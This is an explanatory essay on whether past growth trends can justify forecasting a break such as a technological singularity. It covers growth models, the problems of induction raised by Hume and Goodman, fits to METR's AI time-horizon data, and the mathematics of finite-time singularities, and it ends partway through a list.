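# Predicting a Break from a Trend: Whether Past Growth Can Justify Forecasting a Discontinuity, and What Can Be Said Beyond It

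## Growth curves, breaks and prediction horizons

Extrapolation means estimating future values by assuming that a pattern in past data continues. Demographers extrapolate populations, economists extrapolate output, and engineers extrapolate the speed of computer chips. A break, or discontinuity, is a point at which the old pattern stops describing the data. Any extrapolation assumes that no break occurs before the forecast date, so it is a little odd that some forecasters extrapolate a trend to predict one. They usually start with a record of accelerating growth, extend it until the numbers become overwhelming, and conclude that a transition is coming after which nobody can predict anything. The best-known version is the technological singularity, a proposed transition that usually involves machines more intelligent than people. Its proponents hold that change after it will be extremely fast,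 unpredictable or both.

That conclusion claims both that past data can show a break is coming and that nobody can say anything useful about what follows the break. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept either one and reject the other.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time as a proportion of its size. A gain of 1,000 people in a year is 2 per cent growth for a town of 50,000 but only 0.02 per cent for a city of five million. At a steady rate, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage, so about 35 years at 2 per cent and 10 years at 7 per cent.

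Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time is also constant. It can be slow, though people often use "exponential" to mean fast. A quantity that grows by 0.1% a year is growing exponentially, even though it takes about 700 years to double.

A logistic curve begins almost exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling, typically because something runs out: food, customers, problems left to solve. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, applies it to knowledge. Suppose the universe contains a finite stock of useful facts, and that finding new ones gets harder as people discover more of them. Then knowledge *X* might follow the equation

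*X′* = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*

where *X′* is the increase per unit of time, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is a constant. The growth rate is *r*(*K* − *X*), which shrinks towards zero as *X* approaches *K*. The yearly increase is largest when *X* reaches half of *K*. This is the inflexion point, where the curve stops bending upwards and starts to flatten.

In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises as a power of the quantity's size. Take the simplest case, in which the growth rate is proportional to size. When the quantity has doubled, its growth rate has doubled as well, so the next doubling takes half as long. If doubling takes 25 years at first, it then takes 12.5 years, then 6.25, and so on. Those intervals add up to 50 years however many of them one includes, so the curve reaches infinity in year 50. That date is its finite-time singularity. (Hyperbolic growth belongs to a wider family,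 superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential.)

All three quantities in the table below start at size 1 with a growth rate of 2 per cent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
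| 40 | 2.23 | 2.13 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 2.48 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 7.39 | 5.06 | no value |
| 200 | 54.6 | 9.04 | no value |

After twenty years the exponential and the logistic quantities differ by about 1 per cent, which is less than the measurement error in most historical series. Someone with only those twenty years of data could not tell which curve they were on, and yet by year 200 one quantity is six times the other. The hyperbolic quantity separates sooner, but most of the drama comes in the last decade before year 50. After that the equation gives no meaningful answer. (Put year 100 into the formula and it returns minus one.)

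### Four things people call a discontinuity

A curve that becomes infinite is the most literal kind of discontinuity, but it is a property of an equation, and almost nobody expects a real quantity to follow the equation all the way. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among nine meanings of "technological singularity" that he collected from the literature, and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also criticizes those who assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and therefore dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. An equation can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near the end. Growth must then follow some other pattern, and that change is a break even though nothing became infinite.

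When a quantity jumps off its trend, it gains in a year or two what it would otherwise have gained over decades. If the exponential quantity in the table rose from 1.49 in year 20 to 2.23 in year 21, it would have made twenty years of progress in one. Growth may then resume at the old rate from the higher level. For example, a one-off fall in the cost of producing something can raise output and leave everyone richer, after which growth continues at the old rate. A jump alone is therefore not evidence that growth will be faster afterwards.

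People also speak of a discontinuity when one growth regime replaces another. A growth regime is a period in which one mechanism and one typical growth rate prevail, such as farming or industry. The quantity need not jump when the regime changes. It can simply start growing at a different rate, so the change is easy to miss in its early years. If growth rises from 2 to 4 per cent a year, then after five years the quantity is only about 10 per cent above its old path, which could be mistaken for the result of a temporary rise in growth. After fifty years it is 2.7 times as large as the old trend implied. Sandberg describes a model by the social scientist Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and natural resources affect one another. The model has no finite-time singularity, but it has crises in which growth shifts from one mode to another, possibly within a very short time.

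Finally, a smooth trend can cross a threshold that matters, as when steadily warming water starts to boil. Sandberg gives a formal version called "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line and eventually crosses the human level. He takes the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who argued that fast progress from a very low start is easy to overlook until machines pass through the rather narrow human range. Suppose human scores on some test run from 90 to 110, and machines start at 10 and gain two points a year. The machines then spend forty years below every human and only ten in the human range before they surpass everyone. The break occurs in whatever depends on who scores higher, such as who gets hired, rather than in the scores themselves.

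These four are easy to confuse, and people often use an argument for one as an argument for another. Ordinary extrapolation is the right tool for forecasting a threshold crossing, but it is hard to know where the threshold lies and whether crossing it has the supposed effect. A smooth trend gives very little information about when a jump will come, because a jump is by definition not part of the trend. Forecasting a new growth regime requires either an account of the mechanism that would drive it or a record of how often such changes have happened. A curve that reaches infinity at a certain date shows at most that growth must stop following the curve by then, which could happen because growth levels off.

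### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958 to his colleague John von Neumann, who had died the year before. In a passage that Sandberg reprints, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history. Beyond that point human affairs, as people know them, could not continue. Ulam gave no data, date or mechanism in that sentence, and he did not claim that what came after would be unpredictable.

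In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He based this argument on a feedback loop rather than a historical trend. Whether the explosion would follow depends largely on whether the design problems get harder faster than the designers get better, which Good's definition does not settle. Good also predicted that people would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. They did not, which counts against his timing but does not test the feedback loop.

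Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned these ideas into a single named event in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected the creation of superhuman intelligence to set off runaway change, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and called the event "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The claim that people cannot predict what lies beyond such an event became central with Vinge, who argued that they could not follow the thinking of minds far above their own.

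Vinge's metaphor comes from the physics of black holes, and it has two parts that later writers tended to merge. The Long Now Foundation's account of his idea explains that the event horizon is the region where light disappears from view, while the singularity is the point of extreme density at the centre, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, the laws of science and the ability to predict "would break down". An outside observer cannot see past the horizon because of where they are, whereas the breakdown at the centre is in the laws themselves.

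Vinge told critics in 1998 that he had liked the term "singularity" because it suggests a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He agreed that nothing need become infinite, and thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. The failure of a simple model is a much more modest idea than a wall across the future, because the natural response is to look for a better model. Vinge also treated the singularity as a scenario rather than a deduction. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he called it "not at all a sure thing", only the most likely non-catastrophic future he could see.

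### A break that is not opaque

The 1998 criticism came out of a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea because the many conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion ran for two weeks on a mailing list. Vinge noticed that this group objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind.

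The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, divided the concept into three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone creates minds well beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some date people can foresee nothing, or nothing except what follows from physics. Vinge appeared to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true but people could forecast the results quite well, Bostrom thought that whether to call it a singularity would be a question about words. He cared more that one claim could be true without the others. Vinge accepted this for Verticality, which he described as a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. Max More, another contributor, doubted even that link. He expected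 a superintelligence to speed the world up gradually because it would have to work with slower people and institutions.

Unpredictability in Bostrom's sense is also a much stronger claim than it looks. It means that people cannot know what comes after. Hardly anyone would dispute the weaker claim that we know little about it now. Bostrom had made the point a year earlier in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), where he observed that the claim that people can know nothing about superintelligence is itself philosophical and needs an argument like any other.

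Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, proposed to resolve the confusion by using "singularity" for the event, whether or not anyone can foresee its outcome, and "the horizon" for the limit of foresight. He was replying to a member of the same mailing list who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom objected that on this definition the singularity depends on who is looking and when. If change became immensely fast, feedback loops shortened and computing power exploded, as the singularity's proponents expect, but one person found a way to make a meaningful prediction about it, there would be no singularity for that person. He hoped the new terms would also make the idea less useful as an excuse to stop thinking.

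Sandberg had sorted the meanings along similar lines into three versions, which the novelist and critic Damien Broderick reported to the symposium. In the transcension, people change themselves, or turn into something else, so thoroughly that the result is no longer human. The inflexion point is the moment when a logistic curve of progress stops steepening. The prediction horizon is the date after which people can no longer foresee or understand much of what happens. Transcension and the prediction horizon look alike in advance, but transcension is a change in the world, while the prediction horizon depends on what the forecaster knows and moves when the forecaster learns something. Of the nine meanings in Sandberg's longer list of 2009, the prediction horizon is again the only one that he defines by what people can know.

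The inflexion point of a logistic curve is a clear case of a break beyond which forecasting is still possible. An exponential fitted to the first twenty years of the table's logistic column and extended to year 200 is wrong by a factor of about six, so the break is real. But someone who knows that the ceiling is 10 can forecast the quantity in year 200 or year 300 quite accurately without knowing exactly when the curve will bend. Values long after the bend are therefore easier to predict than values around it. Twenty years of data could not have supplied the ceiling, so it has to come from another source, such as the size of a market or a physical limit.

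A break and a prediction horizon can each occur without the other. Weather forecasts, for example, lose nearly all their skill within a few weeks because small errors in the initial measurements grow until they swamp the forecast, even though the atmosphere goes on behaving as before. A forecaster who announces both a break and a horizon therefore needs to answer separately whether past data can justify forecasting a break and what anyone can forecast beyond it if one comes.

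## How a trend can be used to argue for a break

Extrapolating one trend can predict a break in another. Suppose the water in a bath is 30 centimetres deep and rising by two centimetres a minute, and the rim is at 40. If the tap keeps running, the depth will stop rising in five minutes, because the water will overflow. This prediction might seem self-defeating if the same trend had to both continue and break, but here the flow from the tap continues and the depth departs from its trend as a result.

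Bertrand Russell, in *Principle of induction*, described belief in the uniformity of nature as the belief that everything that happens is an instance of some general law without exceptions. That belief is much weaker than the belief that every visible trend will persist. When a steadily filling bath overflows, the rise in its water level ends, but no law of nature changes. A forecaster can therefore coherently argue from a trend to a break, but has to say which regularity they are holding fixed, and the trend data are often evidence for a different regularity from that one.

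### Four arguments from a trend to a break

The divergence argument starts from a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date:

1. The quantity has followed curve *C* so far.
2. *C* becomes infinite at date *T*.
3. The quantity cannot become infinite.
4. Therefore the quantity will stop following *C* before *T*.

Trend data bear only on premise 1. Premise 2 is algebra, and premise 3 comes from physics or common sense. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak. To conclude that growth will become enormous before the break, the forecaster must also assume that the quantity stays on *C* until shortly before *T*, which none of the premises supports. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic growth were compatible with a singularity around 2052, which they took as the sign of an abrupt transition to a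 new regime. Population growth, they noted, had already peaked in 1970, about eighty years before that date, so the break in population was a slowdown.

Acceleration alone is also not enough to establish Premise 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges, such as growth whose rate rises by one percentage point every decade.

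In the threshold argument, one quantity stays on its trend and something else breaks:

1. The quantity has followed curve *C* so far.
2. It will go on following *C* until date *T*.
3. On *C*, the quantity reaches level *K* at *T*.
4. When the quantity reaches *K*, something else changes abruptly.
5. Therefore that other thing will change abruptly around *T*.

Here the trend data support premise 1 and, by ordinary induction, premise 2. They usually provide no evidence about premise 4, because the quantity has never been at *K*. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites a forecast by METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. That forecast does not settle what would then happen to employment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier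 AI Models* warns that even if AI mastered the eight-hour tasks on its tests, it would not necessarily be able to automate all jobs, partly because the test tasks are much tidier than real work.

The recurrence argument treats breaks themselves as the data:

1. Past breaks had features in common, such as their size or spacing.
2. The next break will share those features.
3. Therefore a break of about that size is likely by about date *T*.

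A long enough historical record can support premise 1. Premise 2 extrapolates from past breaks to the next one, instead of from year to year, and the sample of breaks is usually tiny. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) divided economic history into hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. These three modes give only two transitions, and Hanson concluded only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In a passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he makes the forecast depend on two conditions, that growth really is a series of exponential modes and that a new transition would resemble the old ones. More decades of data from within the industrial mode would add little support for the second condition, far less than a reason to think that the earlier transitions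 had a common cause that still operates.

Finally, a forecaster can argue from a mechanism:

1. The quantity's growth depends on factor *F*.
2. *F* will change by date *T*.
3. Given how growth depends on *F*, that change would push the quantity off its trend.
4. Therefore the quantity will leave its trend by about *T*.

Epidemics are the standard case. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give the textbook formula for an idealised population that mixes evenly. Herd immunity arrives when a share 1 − 1/*R*₀ has caught the disease, where *R*₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. If *R*₀ is 3, the share is two-thirds. An epidemiologist who knows this can forecast the downturn in infections while every case count still fits an exponential. The case counts help with premise 2, since they show how quickly the number of people who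 can still catch the disease is falling. Premises 1 and 3 come from knowledge of how infection works. However, Sandberg and colleagues add that estimates of *R*₀ for a new disease are highly uncertain in the early days, when a forecast would be most valuable.

I. J. Good's case for an intelligence explosion is also an argument from mechanism, but for an upward break. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can diverge only if the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Historical growth curves don't show what the generation time would be for a machine that does not yet exist.

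### Hume, Goodman and the choice of pattern

Each of these arguments assumes that something will stay the same. In 1739, David Hume asked what could justify that assumption. Henderson reconstructs his argument in *The Problem of Induction*. Inferences such as "all the bread I have eaten was nourishing, so the next piece will be" presuppose a Uniformity Principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot support it either, because any argument that the principle will keep working because it has worked so far assumes the principle. Hume concluded that people make these inferences out of custom, or habit, and not because any argument supports them.

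Philosophers have answered Hume in many ways. In one family of replies that Henderson describes, they try to show by reasoning alone that the next loaf will probably nourish, rather than prove that it will. Whichever reply is right, Hume's problem applies as much to a forecast that an economy will grow by 2 per cent next year as to a forecast of a break, so it is not an objection to forecasting breaks in particular.

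Nelson Goodman's problem is more awkward here, because even if people may project past patterns into the future, they still have to decide which ones. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, say 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Extending the first pattern implies that an emerald dug up in 2041 will be green, while extending the second implies that it will be blue. Green is obviously the better bet, but it is hard to explain why without just repeating that it is the sensible choice. Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that past instances support extending the pattern to new ones, and held that "grue" is not.

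"Grows by 3 per cent a year until 2040, then breaks" is much like "grue". It fits every observation to date exactly as well as "keeps growing by 3 per cent a year" does. Goodman had an answer to the natural objection that it contains an arbitrary date. "Bleen" means blue if the object is examined before 2040, and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word that contains a date.

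Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" to "grue" because it is more entrenched, meaning that people have successfully projected "green" many times and "grue" never. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution fails. Even if it works, it only rules out a break in 2040 that nothing supports. A forecaster would still have to choose between exponential growth and growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling, because both patterns are entrenched.

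A more practical reason to treat the dated break differently is that the probability of a break is spread over many years, of which 2040 is only one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a break in the next sixty years and has no idea when. Each year then has about a 1 per cent chance, while "no break in sixty years" has a 40 per cent chance. Continued growth is far more probable than a break in 2040, but less probable than a break at some point in the sixty years. People who argue about whether a break is "likely" are often comparing different pairs of these numbers.

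The other reason is that a known cause can justify a specific date. "Grows until 2040, then breaks" is a reasonable forecast for the output of a mine whose ore will run out in 2040. The ore supply makes the forecast projectible, so this is the mechanism argument again.

Forecasters also run into a version of Goodman's problem whenever they choose a scale. The hyperbolic quantity from the earlier table starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50, while its reciprocal falls by exactly 0.02 every year until it reaches zero. The same numbers can therefore be extrapolated as an explosion or a steady decline, depending on the scale. METR's data provide a less tidy example. METR rates each AI by its time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes on tasks that the AI completes half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated that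 tasks get hardly any more difficult for AIs between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so growth that is steady in human time need not be steady in difficulty.

### Different curves through the same data

Grue is an artificial example, but the exponential and logistic curves in the earlier table raise the same problem, and a higher ceiling makes the problem last longer. The table includes logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000. The curve with a ceiling of 100 starts at 1, as does its matching exponential, which doubles once a year. When the exponential reaches *E*, the logistic curve is at 100*E*/(99 + *E*).

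| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 11 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 4.6 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 20 |
| 6.6 | 99 | 90 | 50 |
| 9.8 | 891 | 471 | 90 |

After three and a half years the quantity has grown tenfold, but the exponential and the lower logistic curve differ by only about 10 per cent, so measurement errors of that size would hide the difference. Three years later the exponential forecast is twice the logistic one.

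Detection is even harder in practice, because a forecaster does not know the growth rate in advance and has to fit it. An exponential that starts about 1 per cent higher and grows about 4 per cent more slowly stays within 1.5 per cent of the lower logistic curve from 1 to 10. With errors of 10 per cent, detecting such a slight bend would take several hundred independent measurements, far more than most historical series contain.

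Better instruments would help only if the forecaster knew the curve was logistic, in which case three exact measurements would determine it, as Sandberg and colleagues show. But they also construct a process that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then starts to slow. Before that point, even infinitely many error-free measurements would give no information about the ceiling. A less contrived example is one of their simulated epidemics, in which a tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two very different settings of those values produce the same case counts for 18 days, after which the counts diverge strongly. The early cases come mostly from one group and carry little information about the other.

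A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a statistical model of long-run growth, pointed out that if you describe a series as "some curve plus an error" and don't specify the error further, every curve fits, because the error can absorb any difference. Saying that history "fits" a curve therefore means something only if you also say how large the errors may be and whether one year's error can carry over into the next.

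### Simplicity, mechanism and held-out data

Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit alone were inadequate for identifying the right model. Forecasters usually respond by also considering simplicity, knowledge of the mechanism and success on held-out data, meaning observations they did not use for fitting. These criteria can rank curves that fit equally well, which answers much of Goodman's worry in practice, but I think they help less with long-range forecasts than people hope.

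The exponential in the example is simpler than the logistic because it has two adjustable numbers (a starting size and a growth rate) instead of three. That makes it a sensible choice for forecasting next year, but its forecast is wrong by a factor of two by year 6.6 and by a factor of ten by year 9.8. Simplicity is a reason to leave out a ceiling that the data do not require, but it is not evidence that growth has no ceiling.

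Knowing the mechanism helps more, but that knowledge has to come from outside the curve. Sandberg and colleagues sampled five noisy points from before the inflexion of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. The standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19, so knowing the growth rate reduced the bias but did not make the estimates more precise. It is far better to know the ceiling itself, as when a disease cannot infect more people than there are.

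A mechanism can also leave open whether a break will come. Ge and colleagues propose that AI capability is the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can grow roughly exponentially as one technology after another takes over, and that it levels off after the last one. Exponential growth so far is therefore compatible with a coming plateau. Whether the plateau comes depends on whether another technology will follow, which we cannot infer from past growth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an example in which none did. Three or four generations of aircraft engine raised the airspeed record to about 3,500 kilometres an hour, where it has stayed because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

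Success on held-out data is the most convincing of these tests, and forecasts of AI progress offer a recent example. In a paper dated 9 February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and put its inflexion in June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They stressed that this was a fit to existing data, that the two curves were not strictly comparable, and that data alone could not rule out either one. METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, whereas squared errors in the time horizon itself depend mostly on the few longest ones. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon that *Over eight months of progress in two* gives as about 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten puts this case first in a list of trends that forecasters declared over too early. According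 to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot still showed exponential growth at its last point, Claude Mythos in May 2026.

The new data ruled out that S-curve, despite its much better fit. They did not rule out S-curves in general, because one with a ceiling ten or a hundred times higher would have matched them. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits just as well as an exponential, although METR calls it a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. METR's better objection is that small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. METR's original exponential did not survive unchanged either. It doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's revised estimates put growth at about tenfold a year.

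It also matters which data the forecaster holds out. Nguyen and Fithian compare statistical models on held-out portions of the results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, which is a good way to improve the measurement of existing AIs. But they do not use release dates to fit the models, and they describe the exponential growth over time as "entirely empirical". To test a forecast, the forecaster has to hold out the most recent years. Even then, success shows only that the curve held over those years. More generally, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, data from the future are missing, and not at random.

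### Forecasting that nothing will break

Rejecting every argument for a break does not show that the trend will continue. "Growth will stay at 2 per cent" is also a forecast, and it relies on Hume's principle and on a choice of pattern just as much as a forecast of a break does. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* makes this point about the world economy. Growth has been roughly constant since 1900, but it rose a great deal over the longer run, and 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another increase.

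Astral Codex Ten suggests a default for people who know nothing about the process behind a trend, which is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In the rule's usual mathematical form, a trend of age *a* has an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of lasting at least another *b* years. For rapid AI progress, counted from 2019, the rule gives a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years. For 120 years of steady economic growth, it gives a 20 per cent chance of a change in either direction within thirty years and an even chance within another 120.

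These numbers are rough. Counting AI progress from 2017 instead lowers the 22 per cent to 18, and Sandberg and colleagues advise caution with a closely related rule. The rule also assumes that the forecaster encounters the trend at a typical point in its duration, but people tend to start asking how long a trend can last once it has become dramatic. Still, using a default like this is more honest than treating "no change" as needing no defence.

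Sceptics about a dramatic future often forecast a plateau instead, which is also a break, and they have a poor record of dating it. M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and Sandberg and colleagues describe many later forecasts of an imminent peak, made while production kept rising. Astral Codex Ten describes repeated forecasts that solar power installations would level off and that falling birth rates would flatten out. Both lists are selections of failures, so they are little help in estimating how often such forecasts go wrong. But Sandberg and colleagues also found a systematic cause. When someone fits an S-curve to data from before the inflexion, the estimated inflexion tends to fall close to the date of the fit, whenever that is.

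In the dispute over economic growth, two people can extrapolate honestly and each think the other is predicting a break from the trend. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20, and more than 20 for the doubling then in progress. Someone who reads the whole list sees doublings getting shorter, with an interruption in recent decades, while someone who starts in 1940 sees doublings of roughly 20 years and no reason to expect anything else. To choose between these readings, we need to know what made the doublings shorten for so long and whether it has stopped for good.

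## Curves that reach infinity at a finite date

World output once took 1,000 years to double and now takes about 20. If doublings keep getting shorter, do they add up to a finite date? It depends on how quickly they shorten. To work that out, forecasters usually write down how fast a quantity grows at each size. The most common equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *A* is the quantity, d*A*/d*t* is its increase per unit of time, *k* is a constant that sets the pace, and *r* measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. An *r* of 1 gives exponential growth at the rate *k*. An *r* of 2 gives the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to size.

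### From feedback to a date

For any *r* above 1, the easiest way to find the date is to follow 1/*A*^(*r*−1) instead of *A*. Calculus shows that it falls by exactly (*r* − 1)*k* per unit of time, however large *A* has become. Anything that falls at a constant speed reaches zero at a finite date, and when 1/*A*^(*r*−1) is zero, *A* is infinite. Starting from *A*₀, this takes

*t*\* = 1 / [(*r* − 1) *k* *A*₀^(*r*−1)]

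The earlier example of hyperbolic growth had *r* = 2 and *k* = 0.02. With *A*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.01 instead, 1/*A* falls by 0.01 a year and reaches zero in year 100. Successive doublings take 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, each half of the time remaining.

When *r* = 1, the formula for *t*\* divides by zero. The logarithm of *A* then rises in a straight line, which it can do forever without *A* becoming infinite at any finite date. When *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. For example, when *r* = ½, the square root of *A* rises in a straight line.

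The table shows how the date depends on *r* when *A* starts at 1 and grows by 1 per cent a year at first.

| *r* | Year in which *A* becomes infinite | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 200 | 71% |
| 1.1 | 1,000 | 93% |
| 1.01 | 10,000 | 99.3% |

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that as the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future but never disappears. This makes growth with *r* = 1.1 hard to identify from historical data. The first two doublings take 67 and 62 years, which most historians would call steady growth, yet the equation still reaches infinity at a finite date.

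### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

A power of *A* is only one possible form for the feedback. Suppose the yearly increase is some other function of size, *f*(*A*). Climbing a small step d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up all the steps from *A*₀ to infinity gives

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the curve has a singularity at *t*\*. Otherwise, *A* keeps growing but is finite at every date. The test requires *f* to stay positive, since growth stalls if it doesn't. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) traces the test to W. F. Osgood in 1898.

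The standard example of superexponential growth that doesn't reach infinity at a finite date is *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*. Its growth rate is log *A*, which rises by the same amount with every doubling, so the doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. With *f*(*A*) = *A*², the doubling times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which have a finite sum.

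Moravec worked out a similar case, *A*(1 + log *A*), which is convenient because its growth rate is not zero when *A* is 1. The table scales it so that growth starts at 1 per cent a year, as in the other cases.

| Year | *f* = 0.01*A* | *f* = 0.01*A*(1 + log *A*) | *f* = 0.01*A*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 5.57 | no value |
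| 200 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |
| 300 | 20.1 | 194 million | no value |

The middle column is a double exponential, meaning its logarithm grows roughly exponentially. In year 50 it is less than 5 per cent below the column that becomes infinite in year 100.

The gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Moravec found that merely squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how a real process could fall into the gap. If there are *A* AI researchers, and each one's contribution to increasing that number is proportional to log *A* because they learn a little from one another, their combined output is proportional to *A* log *A*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But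 Ord concedes that almost any effect that makes research harder as it proceeds would push growth out of the gap.

Growth whose rate rises in equal steps also fails the test. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, Ord notes, the measure grows roughly as *e* to the power 0.05*t*², which is superexponential but finite at every date. Someone who assumed a power law would still predict a singularity. From the first two months, they would calculate an *r* of about 8, because the growth rate doubled while the quantity rose by only a tenth. The next comparisons would give 3.2, 2.1 and 1.7. Each estimate is above 1 and implies a date for infinity, but that date keeps getting later and is never reached.

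### When feedback arrives in rounds

The equations so far assume that feedback is instantaneous, so a machine that gets slightly better at design immediately designs slightly faster. In practice, somebody has to build the next machine first. Ord compares this delay to the one that occurs when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the howl rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

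Suppose the example with *r* = 2 runs in yearly rounds, each adding 1 per cent of *A*² to *A*. By year 100, *A* has grown by only a hundred finite amounts, so it is still finite, at about 30. The same argument works for any year and any *f*, so a singularity is impossible with rounds of fixed length, however strong the feedback. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) makes the same observation about models in which new species or inventions arise from combinations of old ones. The step-by-step versions of these models still have values after the singular date, where the continuous versions have none.

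Annual rounds delay the implausible growth by only a few years. In the same example, *A* is about 400 in year 105 and more than 10²³ in year 110, and a single round that multiplies *A* by billions is hardly more believable than infinity. Longer rounds make a large difference. With rounds of 25 years, *A* is only 3.7 in year 100 and does not pass 1,000 until year 200.

Rounds need not all take the same time, though, and faster machines might shorten the next one. Ord therefore gives each round its own generation time and proves that growth has a singularity exactly when two conditions both hold:

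- The generation times have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
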